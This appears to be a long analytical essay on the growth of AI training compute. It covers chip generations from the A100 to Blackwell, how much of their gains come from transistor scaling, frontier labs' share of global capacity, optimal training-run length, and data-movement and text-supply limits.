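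A developer that already has a suitable building might wait three to six months for its chips to start working, train for about three months, and test for another one to three, for a total of seven to twelve months. Inflection-2 came out six to ten months after H100 deployment began, about as fast as this sequence allows. Grok 3 took 21 to 25 months from the same starting point, so something else must explain the extra year.

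Much of that year probably went into assembling and housing a larger cluster. Patel and Nishball calculated in June 2024 that a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts for its computing equipment alone. El Capitan, the largest supercomputer at an American national laboratory, needs about 30 megawatts. No single data center building then had room for a new installation of that size, so developers had to spread their chips over several buildings on one campus, and xAI converted an old factory in Memphis. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) reports that the leading training clusters reached 100,000 chips in 2024, and lists construction, permits and power among the limits on further growth.

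Gigawatt-scale data centers, the next step in scale, take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 years. A developer can start building before the chips exist and install the newest ones when the site opens, so construction does not add two years to the age of every chip. But the developer must choose the size of the site two years ahead. The computing speed of the largest runs has grown by about 3.6× a year, so to keep up with the trend, a site must be about 15 times as fast when it opens as the largest training cluster was when construction began. If the developer plans for less, the site can fall behind the trend even with the newest chips.

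Installed chips also take time to reach full performance. Patel and Nishball report benchmarks in which 128 H100s trained a model the size of GPT-3 with successive versions of Nvidia's software. Between January and December 2024, utilization on 16-bit numbers rose from 34% to 54%, so the same chips did over 50% more work. That gain exceeds the average annual increase in peak speed from new hardware. On 8-bit numbers, utilization rose from 29.5% to 39.5%. A cluster of 128 chips is easier to run efficiently than one of 100,000, so the gain for frontier models may have been smaller. Meta achieved 41% utilization on its 16,000 chips.

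Early GB200 systems had more basic problems. The copper connections inside each rack failed often, and operators lacked good tools for finding faults. Patel and Nishball estimated that owning and running a GB200 cost about 1.6 times as much per chip as an H100. A developer would therefore gain from switching only if the GB200 trained models at least 1.6 times as fast, including the time lost to failures. While it was uncertain whether it would, it made sense to keep training on the H100, which was three years old but reliable.

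Finally, developers with a large site may choose not to use all of it for one model. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated the number of runs the site could complete in a month. Twenty runs would use about 4e26 FLOP, so the site could have matched Grok 4's training compute in five or six weeks. Nine months later, GPT-6 Astra had used only about twice as much compute as Grok 4, according to the press estimate. The remaining chips were not necessarily idle, because developers were also running experiments and serving users. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, construction continued while growth in training runs slowed, so computing capacity increased relative to the size of a run.

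### Testing the tenfold prediction

Cannell predicted that typical training compute would rise about tenfold within a few years as Nvidia sold Hopper chips, even if hardware stopped improving. The rise was larger than he expected. Chinchilla, one of the leading language models when he wrote, used 6e23 FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it thought had used at least 1e25 FLOP, about 17 times as much as Chinchilla. Grok 4 used about 800 times as much as Chinchilla.

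However, much of the initial rise did not need Hopper. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the older Ampere chips, using 2.1e25 FLOP, eight times as much as PaLM. The companies with the most money could increase training compute by using more of the chips already on sale.

Later events fit Cannell's account better. In June 2024, Patel and Nishball observed that models released since GPT-4 had used roughly as much training compute as GPT-4, because nobody had managed to put far more into a single model. Epoch AI's estimates show some growth, with Gemini Ultra at 5e25 FLOP in December 2023. Grok 3 then used 4.6e26 FLOP, about nine times as much, and became the first model in Epoch AI's data above 1e26. One would expect a pause followed by a jump if large runs had to wait for a new generation of chips.

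The size of the jump is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 used 3e25 FLOP, and Tom's Hardware reports that xAI pretrained Grok 3 with ten times as much compute. That would put Grok 3 at 3e26 FLOP, about a third less than Epoch AI's own estimate. Even the lower figure is six times Gemini Ultra's total.

The jump also involved many more chips, so Hopper explains only part of it. Grok 4 is the best model for separating the effect of better chips from that of more chips, because Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours. GPT-4's training took about 46 million chip-hours, assuming 20,000 A100s ran for 95 days, the middle of the reported range. The shares below are logarithmic, as in the earlier breakdown of growth.

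| | GPT-4 | Grok 4 | Ratio | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 46 million | 246 million | 5.4 | 53% |
| Peak 16-bit FLOP/s per chip | 3.1e14 | 9.9e14 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Implied utilization | 41% | 57% | 1.4 | 11% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.1e25 | 5e26 | 24 | 100% |

Faster chips account for a little over a third of the increase, and more chip-hours for about half. The utilization figures come from dividing out the other factors. Grok 4's 57% is above the usual range for large runs, so xAI may have done some of the work with 8-bit numbers, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Epoch AI warns that its figures for Grok 4 rely on vague public statements from xAI.

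Llama 3.1 405B shows the H100's effect more clearly, because Meta used fewer chips than OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates Llama's training compute at 3.8e25 FLOP, 1.8 times GPT-4's. At the reported 41% utilization, 16,000 H100s would have needed about 68 days. Meta could complete a larger training run in less time with 20% fewer chips because each H100 did about three times as much work a day as an A100. Replacing OpenAI's A100s one for one with H100s would have roughly tripled its training compute over the same number of days.

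Training with shorter numbers can make up part of the difference. An H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers is about 6.3 times an A100's on 16-bit numbers, which is very close to Cannell's estimate of the gain from Hopper. But Patel and Nishball report lower utilization for 8-bit training on H100s, up to 35%, compared with 40% for 16-bit training. If the A100s also ran at 40%, an H100 using 8-bit numbers would do about 5.5 times as much work as an A100. A tenfold rise would then need 1.8 times as many chip-hours, compared with 3.2 times if the developer kept to 16-bit numbers.

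Cannell estimated that 1e25 FLOP would take less than 1,000 GPU-years and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. That estimate has held up well, although he allowed for a higher cost than Grok 4's figures imply. xAI used about 50 times as much computation to train Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that the training took about 28,000 GPU-years and cost $490 million, or roughly 560 GPU-years and $10 million per 1e25 FLOP.

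The move to Blackwell seems to follow the same pattern. SemiAnalysis, which publishes Patel and Nishball's work, puts a GB200's 16-bit speed at about 2.5 times an H100's. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 3 each used around 100,000 chips, and Astra's reported training compute is about 2.2 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. The closeness of the two ratios may be partly luck, since the Astra figure is secondhand and its training time is unknown. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a gain of 2.5 to 3.2 times in chip speed covers only seven to nine months of growth, and Nvidia has announced a new generation about every two years. The rest of the growth has to come from more chips, longer runs, higher utilization or number formats with fewer bits.

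## How much of the gain in AI chips comes from smaller transistors

Nvidia's H100 performs about three times as many 16-bit operations a second as the A100 it replaced but has only 1.5 times as many transistors, so much of the extra speed must have come from something other than the added transistors. Cannell expected training compute to keep rising for some years even if Moore's Law had ended, because Hopper, the H100's generation of chips, was about to go on sale. For later generations, his argument depends on whether designers can repeat the gains that did not come from smaller transistors.

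### Other ways to make a chip faster

The simplest way to speed up a chip without shrinking its transistors is to use shorter numbers. A circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so several 8-bit multipliers fit in the space of one 32-bit multiplier. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and take less time to move. But they make calculations less accurate, because fewer bits mean coarser rounding.

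Matrix units reduce the energy a processor spends on overhead. Before a processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and then collect the numbers. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2024), put the energy needed for this at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), 20 times the 1.5 picojoules needed for a 16-bit multiplication and addition. A matrix instruction starts many multiplications at once, so the same 30 picojoules supports 110 picojoules of arithmetic. Nvidia added its first matrix units in 2017. Each could multiply two 4×4 grids of 16-bit numbers and add a third grid in a single clock cycle, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

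Chips can also skip multiplications by zero, a technique called sparsity. Since the A100, Nvidia's matrix units have been able to do this when at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero. This doubles a chip's rated speed, but only for networks with that pattern. The speeds below exclude sparsity unless stated otherwise.

A manufacturer can also make the chip bigger or give it more power. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, and Nvidia's largest dies have reached that limit, so each Blackwell chip joins two dies. Nvidia's fastest data center chip drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025. Finally, designers can remove circuits that AI does not need. The B300 has very few of the 64-bit units that scientific computing uses, presumably because Nvidia wanted the space for AI arithmetic.

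### From the A100 to the H100

Cannell credited Hopper with 1.6 times as many transistors, a doubling from better matrix units and another doubling from 8-bit numbers. These figures can be checked against Nvidia's specifications. The A100 speeds below are from slides that ACM, a computing society, hosts online, and the H100 speeds are from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023).

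| | A100 | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 54 billion | 80 billion | 1.5 |
| Power | 400 W | 700 W | 1.75 |
| 16-bit operations a second | 312 trillion | 990 trillion | 3.2 |
| 8-bit integer operations a second | 624 trillion | 1,980 trillion | 3.2 |
| 16-bit on the A100, 8-bit on the H100 | 312 trillion | 1,980 trillion | 6.3 |

Cannell's first two factors multiply to 3.2, the same as the measured gain at equal precision. The split between them is slightly off, because the transistor count rose by a factor of 1.5. That leaves a factor of a little over 2 for everything else, including faster clocks, higher power and better matrix units. Speed per watt improved by a factor of only 1.8.

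Developers get the doubling from 8-bit numbers only if they switch to the 8-bit floating-point format that Hopper added. The A100 could already process 8-bit integers at twice its 16-bit speed, but developers used those mainly to run finished models. The floating-point format covers a wider range of values, which makes it better suited to training.

The specifications also explain why Cannell's peak speed for Hopper was nearly twice the usual rating. His figure of 3.6e15 operations a second is close to the H100's 8-bit rating with sparsity, about 4e15. His figure for Ampere, 6e14, matches the A100's 16-bit rating with sparsity. Both figures are too high for ordinary training, but the ratio between them is about right.

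The two dies are nearly the same size, so almost all the extra transistors came from packing them more densely. On a logarithmic scale, the extra transistors account for 34% of the gain at equal precision and 21% of the sixfold gain. These shares assume that speed rises in proportion to the number of transistors. They may understate the importance of density, because larger matrix units require more transistors. Without denser transistors, Nvidia would have had to remove something else to fit larger matrix units on a die of the same size.

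### Nvidia's account of twelve years

Dally's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) covers a longer period, breaking down the thousandfold gain from NVIDIA's K20X, a 2012 chip, to the H100. His 2024 version extends the breakdown to the B200, which is about 5,000 times as fast as the K20X.

| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Share of gain to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16× | 32× | 41% |
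| Matrix and other complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | 8% |
| Larger total die area | | 2× | 8% |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× | 100% |

This is Nvidia's own account, and the comparison favors the company. The K20X had no features designed for AI, and its speed is for 32-bit numbers, whereas the B200's is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Dally was also measuring inference, the running of finished models, which can use shorter numbers than training can. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* contrasts these gains with an earlier generation's reliance on smaller and faster transistors. That contrast is useful to Nvidia because it designs its chips but buys their manufacturing from TSMC.

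A factor of 3 for the manufacturing process also looks low, given how many more transistors there are. Nvidia's specifications list 7.1 billion for the K20X and 208 billion for the B200, which is 29 times as many. Dally attributes a factor of 2 to die area, so density must have risen about 15-fold. He presumably counted only the improvement in each transistor's speed or energy use under "process", and included the benefits of having more transistors under other headings. If the process is credited with the full 15-fold increase in density, its share of the total gain rises from 13% to about 31%.

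Smaller transistors therefore account for between an eighth and a third of the gain, depending on how much of the benefit from matrix units and shorter number formats we attribute to the chip area they occupy.

### Measured trends in speed

In Epoch AI's 2023 study of 47 chips that researchers used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023, speed on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.3 years, close to the pace of Moore's Law. This trend excludes the gains from matrix units and shorter number formats, so it is the nearest historical measure of what better manufacturing contributed, although larger dies and higher power also helped. On average, the same chip ran about eight times as fast with 16-bit matrix units as with 32-bit arithmetic, which equals about seven years of progress at that rate.

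Del Sozzo and colleagues found much faster growth in 102 Nvidia data center chips released from 2007 to 2025. They combined ordinary and matrix arithmetic into one trend because chip space used for one kind of arithmetic unit can't be used for the other.

| Measure | Doubling time, Epoch AI (2010–2023) | Doubling time, Del Sozzo and colleagues (2007–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on 32-bit numbers | 2.3 years | 1.67 years |
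| Speed on 16-bit numbers | | 1.43 years |
| Memory capacity | 4 years | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.1 years | 3.4 years |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 2.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | | 2.0 years |

The 16-bit trend is uneven. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for earlier chips. The trend therefore includes a one-time gain from switching to 16-bit numbers, and another from adding matrix units a year later. The researchers estimate that these changes together raised speed roughly tenfold. The speed of each year's fastest chip grew by 69% a year over 18 years. Without a tenfold jump, it would have grown by about 48% a year, much closer to the 41% implied by Moore's Law.

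Mixing number formats exaggerates progress even more. "Huang's Law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, holds that AI chips became 1,000 times faster between 2016 and 2024. The claim compares 19 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers with 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers with sparsity. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online analysis of training compute, puts a Blackwell chip's 16-bit speed at about 2,500 trillion, so the thousandfold gain is the product of about 130× at equal precision, 4× from shorter numbers and 2× from sparsity. The 130× gain is still 84% a year over eight years, but it includes the speedup from adding the first matrix units and the second die.

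Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that 16-bit speed has risen 32.5% a year relative to memory bandwidth. The peak figures therefore increasingly overstate the gain for work that depends on moving data.

### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI's 2023 study found that 32-bit price-performance improved by about 39% a year. Epoch AI's current estimate, which covers all AI chips sold since 2023, is 49% a year, a doubling every 1.7 years. It measures the performance that the average dollar bought each quarter, adjusted for inflation, so it depends on which chips customers bought as well as which chips were available.

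Almost all of that improvement came with the move to Blackwell, which roughly doubled the average. The move from Ampere to Hopper had added little. Cannell later remarked that the H100's price had risen roughly in proportion to its speed.

Blackwell's transistors were only slightly better than Hopper's. A Blackwell chip has 2.5 times the H100's 16-bit speed, but it contains two dies, so each die is only about 25% faster than an H100. If price-performance doubled while speed rose by a factor of 2.5, the price of a chip rose by only about 25%, for roughly twice as much silicon. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI's average also covers other chips. Nvidia could afford such a small increase because manufacturing is a minor part of the price. Price-performance can therefore improve for years without cheaper transistors, as long as the seller accepts a smaller margin on each unit of computing.

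Shortly before the H100 launched, another forum user offered Cannell an even $1,000 bet that computing per dollar would double at least every three years over the next six years, but they never agreed on terms. Cannell later said he should have taken the bet if it covered only the main chips for training large models, because the H100 had barely improved on the A100. He would now be losing that bet, by Epoch AI's estimate since 2023.

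### Transistor scaling now

TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which reached customers in 2023, raised the transistor density of the densest chips by about 35%, according to one independent review. That gain took about three years from the previous major process, but would have taken about ten months if density doubled every two years. AI chips are only now benefiting from it. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a refined version of the previous major process, and Rubin is Nvidia's first AI chip generation at 3 nanometers.

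SRAM, the memory cells on the processor, has improved even less. It holds data close to the arithmetic units so that the chip does not have to fetch it from HBM. TSMC's 2-nanometer process and Intel's 18A process fit about 38 million bits of SRAM into a square millimeter, less than 20% more than before. If arithmetic units shrink faster than SRAM, a designer has to give a larger share of the chip to memory or let the arithmetic units wait longer for data.

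The cost per transistor may even have risen. According to a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, it was lowest in 2011, and by the 3-nanometer generation it was back to about its 2005 level. The cost of a transistor is the cost of a finished wafer divided by the number of transistors on it, so it rises only if wafer cost grows faster than transistor density. For example, if density improves by 35% and a wafer costs 50% more, each transistor costs 11% more.

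Hennessy (2026) writes in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that new processes are also arriving less often. He notes that the semiconductor industry stopped producing its original roadmap about ten years ago, after 25 years, because the targets had become too hard to meet. In the successor roadmap, the date for the finest wiring to reach a half-pitch (half the distance between neighboring lines) of 8 nanometers has slipped from 2028 to 2033. This is partly because manufacturers have found other ways to save space, such as moving the power wiring to the back of the chip.

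### Whether Moore's Law has ended

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, argues that physical limits have made Moore's Law ineffective and that AI chips now improve faster without it, Wccftech reports. He has a commercial reason to say so, but Cannell, who had none, reached the same conclusion about transistor scaling from TSMC's public roadmap. Cannell estimated that transistors in Nvidia's chips used about 5e-18 joules per switch, while the practical minimum was about 2e-18. He thought density could still rise by a factor of 10 to 100. But a chip with many times more transistors, each using nearly as much energy as before, would overheat unless most of them were switched off at any given time.

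Transistor counts are still rising, though. The B200 has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100, which Nvidia announced two years earlier, so the number per chip more than kept up with Moore's Law. Moore himself included larger chips as a source of growth in transistor counts. But the B200 counts as one chip only because Nvidia joins two dies, each with just 30% more transistors than an H100.

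Moore's Law has ended for cost per component, the measure Moore started from. It still holds for the number of transistors per package, but density growth has slowed considerably. For training compute, this slowdown matters more than the higher transistor count, because adding transistors with a second die uses more of TSMC's production.

Forecasts of a final limit vary widely. The Asterisk essay predicted that transistors would stop shrinking around 2030, when heat would start to switch them at random and lithography could not print finer features. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimated that if transistors stopped shrinking at about 0.7 nanometers, the best chips would reach between 1e14 and 1e15 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. The fastest chip in Epoch AI's 2023 study already reached 9e13 without matrix units. By that estimate, chips could become only about 1.1 to 11 times faster,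 which would take between a few months and eight years if speed doubled every 2.3 years.

### Which gains can continue

Critics of Huang's Law doubted early on that design could replace transistor scaling. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes the technology journalist Joel Hruska, who argued in 2020 that Huang's Law could not exist independently of Moore's Law and that manufacturers were using up the easy improvements. Nvidia's chips have kept getting faster since then, but Dally's own figures support part of the objection.

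Matrix units have little energy overhead left to cut. Dally estimates that it is now 16–22% of the energy spent on arithmetic, compared with 2,000% for a single 16-bit operation. Eliminating it would allow only about a fifth more arithmetic for the same energy.

Shorter numbers can still speed up training, since developers who train with 16-bit numbers can move to 8-bit numbers, and later perhaps to 4-bit ones. Each halving usually doubles speed, and the B300 is about three times as fast on 4-bit as on 8-bit numbers. But Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that numbers can keep getting shorter. After 4 bits only two halvings remain, and a one-bit number can take just two values. Removing 64-bit circuits is also a one-time gain, and most of them are already gone from the B300.

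Sparsity could help more if developers learned to train networks with many zeros. Dally expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware about ten times more efficient. This is a manufacturer's forecast, and the gain would be much smaller than the 1,250-fold efficiency gain he reported for the previous twelve years.

Nvidia can keep joining dies, and chips can run at faster clock speeds if given more power. Neither makes silicon more productive, and both strain supply because each chip then needs more wafers, packaging, memory and electricity. Stacking transistors in layers, however, raises density without shrinking them. The Asterisk essay reports that stacking the two types of transistor in a circuit could double density, and that Intel was aiming for a tenfold gain by 2030 with new materials. But stacked circuits are harder to cool, so memory may benefit more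 than processors, which run hotter.

### What training compute would lose

If transistor density stopped improving, the immediate effect on training compute would be small. Faster chips have multiplied training compute by about 1.41 a year, and density accounts for only part of that. The table starts from fivefold annual growth and removes the part due to density, using different estimates of density's share of the chip gains. The last column expresses the growth lost over five years as months of growth at the old rate.

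| Share of chip speed gains due to density | Growth in training compute without it | Time lost after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (Dally's process factor) | 4.8× a year | 2 months |
| 34% (A100 to H100 at equal precision) | 4.5× a year | 4 months |
| 100% (if all other gains also stopped) | 3.5× a year | 13 months |

The middle row is the most reasonable estimate for the first few years, since designers could still use shorter numbers and improve their layouts. The loss would then grow, because most of the other gains are one-time improvements and new circuits need space on the chip. After a decade without denser transistors, the last row would probably be more accurate.

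These figures assume that developers keep adding chips and lengthening training runs as they have since 2020, and the importance of density depends heavily on whether they do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses the same growth rates for chip area and performance per area through 2027 as the commenter's formula for chip supply. In the slower period that the commenter expected after 2028, training compute would double every 19 months, or every 32 months if performance per area stopped improving.

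## Whether training compute can keep growing faster than chip output

The largest source of growth in training compute has been the use of more chips per run. The number of chips per run can grow faster than chip production only while developers take a rising share of the chips in operation, so the outlook depends on how large a share is left to take.

### The room left

About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, if a chip takes one quarter to start work after its sale. At 40% utilization, all of them together could perform about 5e28 FLOP in 90 days:

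16 million × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 5e28 FLOP

In three months, that capacity could supply 100 times the training compute of Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run.

If the largest runs grow by a factor of c each year and capacity by a factor of k, a run's share of capacity grows by a factor of c/k each year. The share rises tenfold in ln 10 / ln(c/k) years and a hundredfold in twice that time.

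| Growth in largest runs | Growth in capacity | Years until one run needs 10% | Years until one run needs 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 5× | 3× | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 5× | 2.5× | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 6× | 2.5× | 2.6 | 5.3 |

The middle rows use the central estimate for training compute. At that rate, one run would need a tenth of the world's capacity in about 3 to 5 years and all of it in about 7 to 9. The outer rows use the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval and show how sensitive these times are to small changes in the growth rates.

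The table assumes that every run lasts 90 days. If run length keeps growing 1.4× a year, the number of H100-equivalents in a run has to grow only about 3.6× a year for compute to grow fivefold. At that rate, a single run would not need a tenth of capacity for about 6 to 13 years.

The share has hardly changed so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that computing capacity has recently grown 2.6× a year, which implies roughly 31 million H100-equivalents by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's reported training compute, just under 1e27 FLOP, is about 1% of what those chips could do in 90 days, the same as Grok 4's share nine months earlier. Unless the Astra estimate is far too low, the countdown in the table has not started yet.

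### The laboratories' share

A developer's whole fleet of chips is much larger than the part it uses for its largest training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers used for all purposes in December 2025. The last two columns divide those estimates by the installed base, which is 16 million H100-equivalents assuming a delivery delay of one quarter, or 12 million assuming two.

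| Developer | H100-equivalents (millions) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | 5% |
| Total | 6.13 | | 38% | 51% |

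The estimates for Google and Meta are the least certain, because both companies own far more chips than their AI labs use. Google says that about half of its machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and Meta runs large models to choose which posts and ads to show people. Smaller developers and users of openly available models probably account for much of the remaining capacity.

In 90 days at 40% utilization, OpenAI's fleet could perform about 5.4e27 FLOP, or 11 times Grok 4's training compute. The world's installed base was about nine times as large as that fleet, so it could perform about 100 times Grok 4's training compute under the same conditions. A developer can therefore enlarge its biggest training run by using more of its current fleet or by renting chips that others use now.

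The leading laboratories have been increasing their share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of a neighboring site for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of Anthropic's total at the end of 2025. Anthropic gained that capacity without waiting for new chips, but xAI is also one of the five laboratories, so the group's share stayed the same.

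In May 2026, Epoch AI considered a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing capacity and quadruple their own each year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If world capacity grows only 2.6× a year, as it has recently, they reach 80% in a little over three years. If all five laboratories quadrupled their capacity each year while the world total tripled, they could sustain that pace for only 2.3 to 3.4 years, until sometime between the spring of 2028 and the middle of 2029.

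A developer would reach this limit before the one for a single run. It could still reassign most of its own chips to training, but it could no longer expand its fleet faster than the industry makes chips.

After that, the laboratories' computing power could grow fourfold a year only if the world's did too. With price-performance improving by 49% a year, capital spending would have to grow about 2.7× annually. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and about $7 trillion in 2029, roughly 7% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Without that speedup, it still does not expect progress to stop, since even constant spending would keep adding chips.

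Capital spending also overstates how many new chips are being added. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of the nearly $700 billion the large cloud companies are expected to spend this year pays for data center leases, power contracts and maintenance.

### How long a run can last

Training for more days on the same chips raises training compute without raising the developer's share of the world's chips. But a developer that starts early has to use older chips and older training methods. Researchers at Epoch AI have modeled how this limits the length of a run.

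Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish by date T. Price-performance grows exponentially at rate g, starting from H₀. If the developer buys its chips and begins training on date S, each dollar buys

F(S) = H₀e^(gS) × (T − S)

The first part rises with a later start, because the chips are better. The second falls, because they have less time to run. The derivative with respect to S is

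H₀e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1]

and it equals zero when g(T − S) = 1. The best length for a run is therefore L = 1/g. The faster things improve, the shorter the run should be.

The original estimate of g for chips was 0.281, or 32% a year, which gives a best training run length of 3.55 years. A developer that waits may also gain from better training methods and a larger budget, and their growth rates add to g.

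| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 42.6 months |
| Chips and training methods | 1.20 | 10.0 months |
| Chips and budget | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, training methods and budget | 2.2 | 5.4 months |

Epoch AI later updated the second row, using annual improvements of 3× in training methods and 1.35× in chips. The logarithms of these rates sum to 1.40, so the best run length is 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2. Epoch left out growing budgets because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run. If training time keeps growing by 1.4× a year, frontier language models will reach this length around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

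Most of the benefit of longer training comes well before the formal limit of 8.6 months. A run of length L achieves gL × e^(1 − gL) of the best possible result. With g at 1.40, a three-month run achieves 67% of the maximum and a six-month run 94%. Going from six months to 8.6 adds only another 6%.

Developers do not seem to make the decision this way. The student project that measured the age of chips in 95 training runs also tested the model. The longest run in its data lasted six months, which exceeds only the 5.4-month limit. But if developers traded training time against better chips, longer runs should have used less cost-effective chips than shorter runs from the same year. The project found no such relationship except in 2016, for which it had only four runs. Longer runs also consistently gave more computation per dollar, even among the larger runs, so developers could have saved money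 by training for longer but chose not to.

One reason is that the model counts the full price of the chips against a single run, although their owner can reuse them. For a developer that rents chips, the model absurdly implies waiting until just before the deadline and then renting an enormous number of them for a moment. One of the model's developers has since said that companies mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expected a limit of about a year to hold.

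The limit is therefore a plausible rough ceiling, even though the model describes developers' reasoning badly. Lengthening training runs from 90 days to 8.6 months would nearly triple the training compute available from the same chips. Once developers had used up that gain, they would have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing 5× a year.

### How many chips one run can use

Chips training the same model have to exchange results, and this takes up a larger share of the time as a run grows. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes an analysis by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that a three-month run with existing techniques and hardware could not use its chips efficiently above about 2e28 FLOP.

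Training consists mainly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which developers divide among the chips. Multiplying two grids with d rows and d columns takes about 2d³ FLOP, but a chip has to read or write only about 3d² numbers. Halving d leaves a chip with an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data movement. As developers divide the work into smaller pieces, the chips eventually spend more time moving data than calculating.

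To train a larger model in the same time, a developer has to split the work of each training step into smaller pieces. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the best use of a training budget is to give a model about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Total compute then grows with the square of the number of parameters. The arithmetic in one step grows only about in proportion to the parameters, so a larger model also needs more steps. To finish them all in three months, the developer has to complete each step faster by spreading it over more chips.

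At some point, even unlimited chips would not help, because every message between chips takes a minimum time. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens. If each step processes B tokens, training takes 20N/B steps. In every step, the calculation passes forward and backward through the model's layers, with about four exchanges per layer that have to happen one after another. If each exchange takes at least t_latency, the model can finish within t_train only if

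N ≤ (t_train × B) / (80 × number of layers × t_latency)

If a training run lasts three months and uses 4 million tokens per step, and the model has 120 layers with 9 microseconds per exchange, the limit is about 400 trillion parameters, or 2e31 FLOP. Training compute growing fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra would not reach this "latency wall" before the early 2030s.

The efficiency limit of 2e28 FLOP is much closer. It is 40 times Grok 4's training compute, and less than half of what all the chips running at the end of 2025 could perform in 90 days. A single three-month run would become inefficient before it could use all those chips. At fivefold growth from Astra, the largest run would reach the limit in mid-2028.

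Developers might be able to raise the efficiency limit by processing more text in each training step, so that training takes fewer steps and the chips exchange results less often. Beyond a certain size, larger steps bring diminishing returns, but nobody knows exactly where that point lies for very large models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the useful step size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. When they used a faster rate from another 2024 paper, their estimate of the limit rose to about 3e30 FLOP, 60 times the capacity calculated for the end of 2025.

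Better hardware is a less promising solution, because memory speed, network speed and the delay on each message would all have to improve together. The H100's efficient limit was lower than the A100's because its arithmetic had sped up more than its connections. Larger runs would still be possible past the limit, but each useful operation would cost more.

Training text could run short at a similar scale. In 2025, Vladimir Nesov argued in *Slowdown After 2028* that models which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token may need about 240 tokens per parameter, 12 times the Chinchilla ratio. A run of 4e27 FLOP would then need 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before 2023, unfiltered for quality. Developers can apparently train on the same text about five times without much loss. Because the text requirement grows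 with the square root of compute, five passes through the archive would be enough for about 3.6e28 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* is more optimistic about data. It estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words and will grow 50% by 2030, and suggests that images, video and audio could triple the supply. It also projects that a single training run in 2030 could use 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, for a total of 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from Astra would give about 1e30 FLOP at the end of 2030. That is within Epoch's range but would require far more text than Nesov's estimate allows.

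### Why the largest run can fall behind capacity

A developer also needs its chips for experiments and for answering users' requests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between serving users and research and development, which includes training. Research and development had a larger share in 2024. According to Epoch AI, which drew on reporting by The Information, Anthropic's computing in 2025 cost $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for serving users, a split of about 60 to 40.

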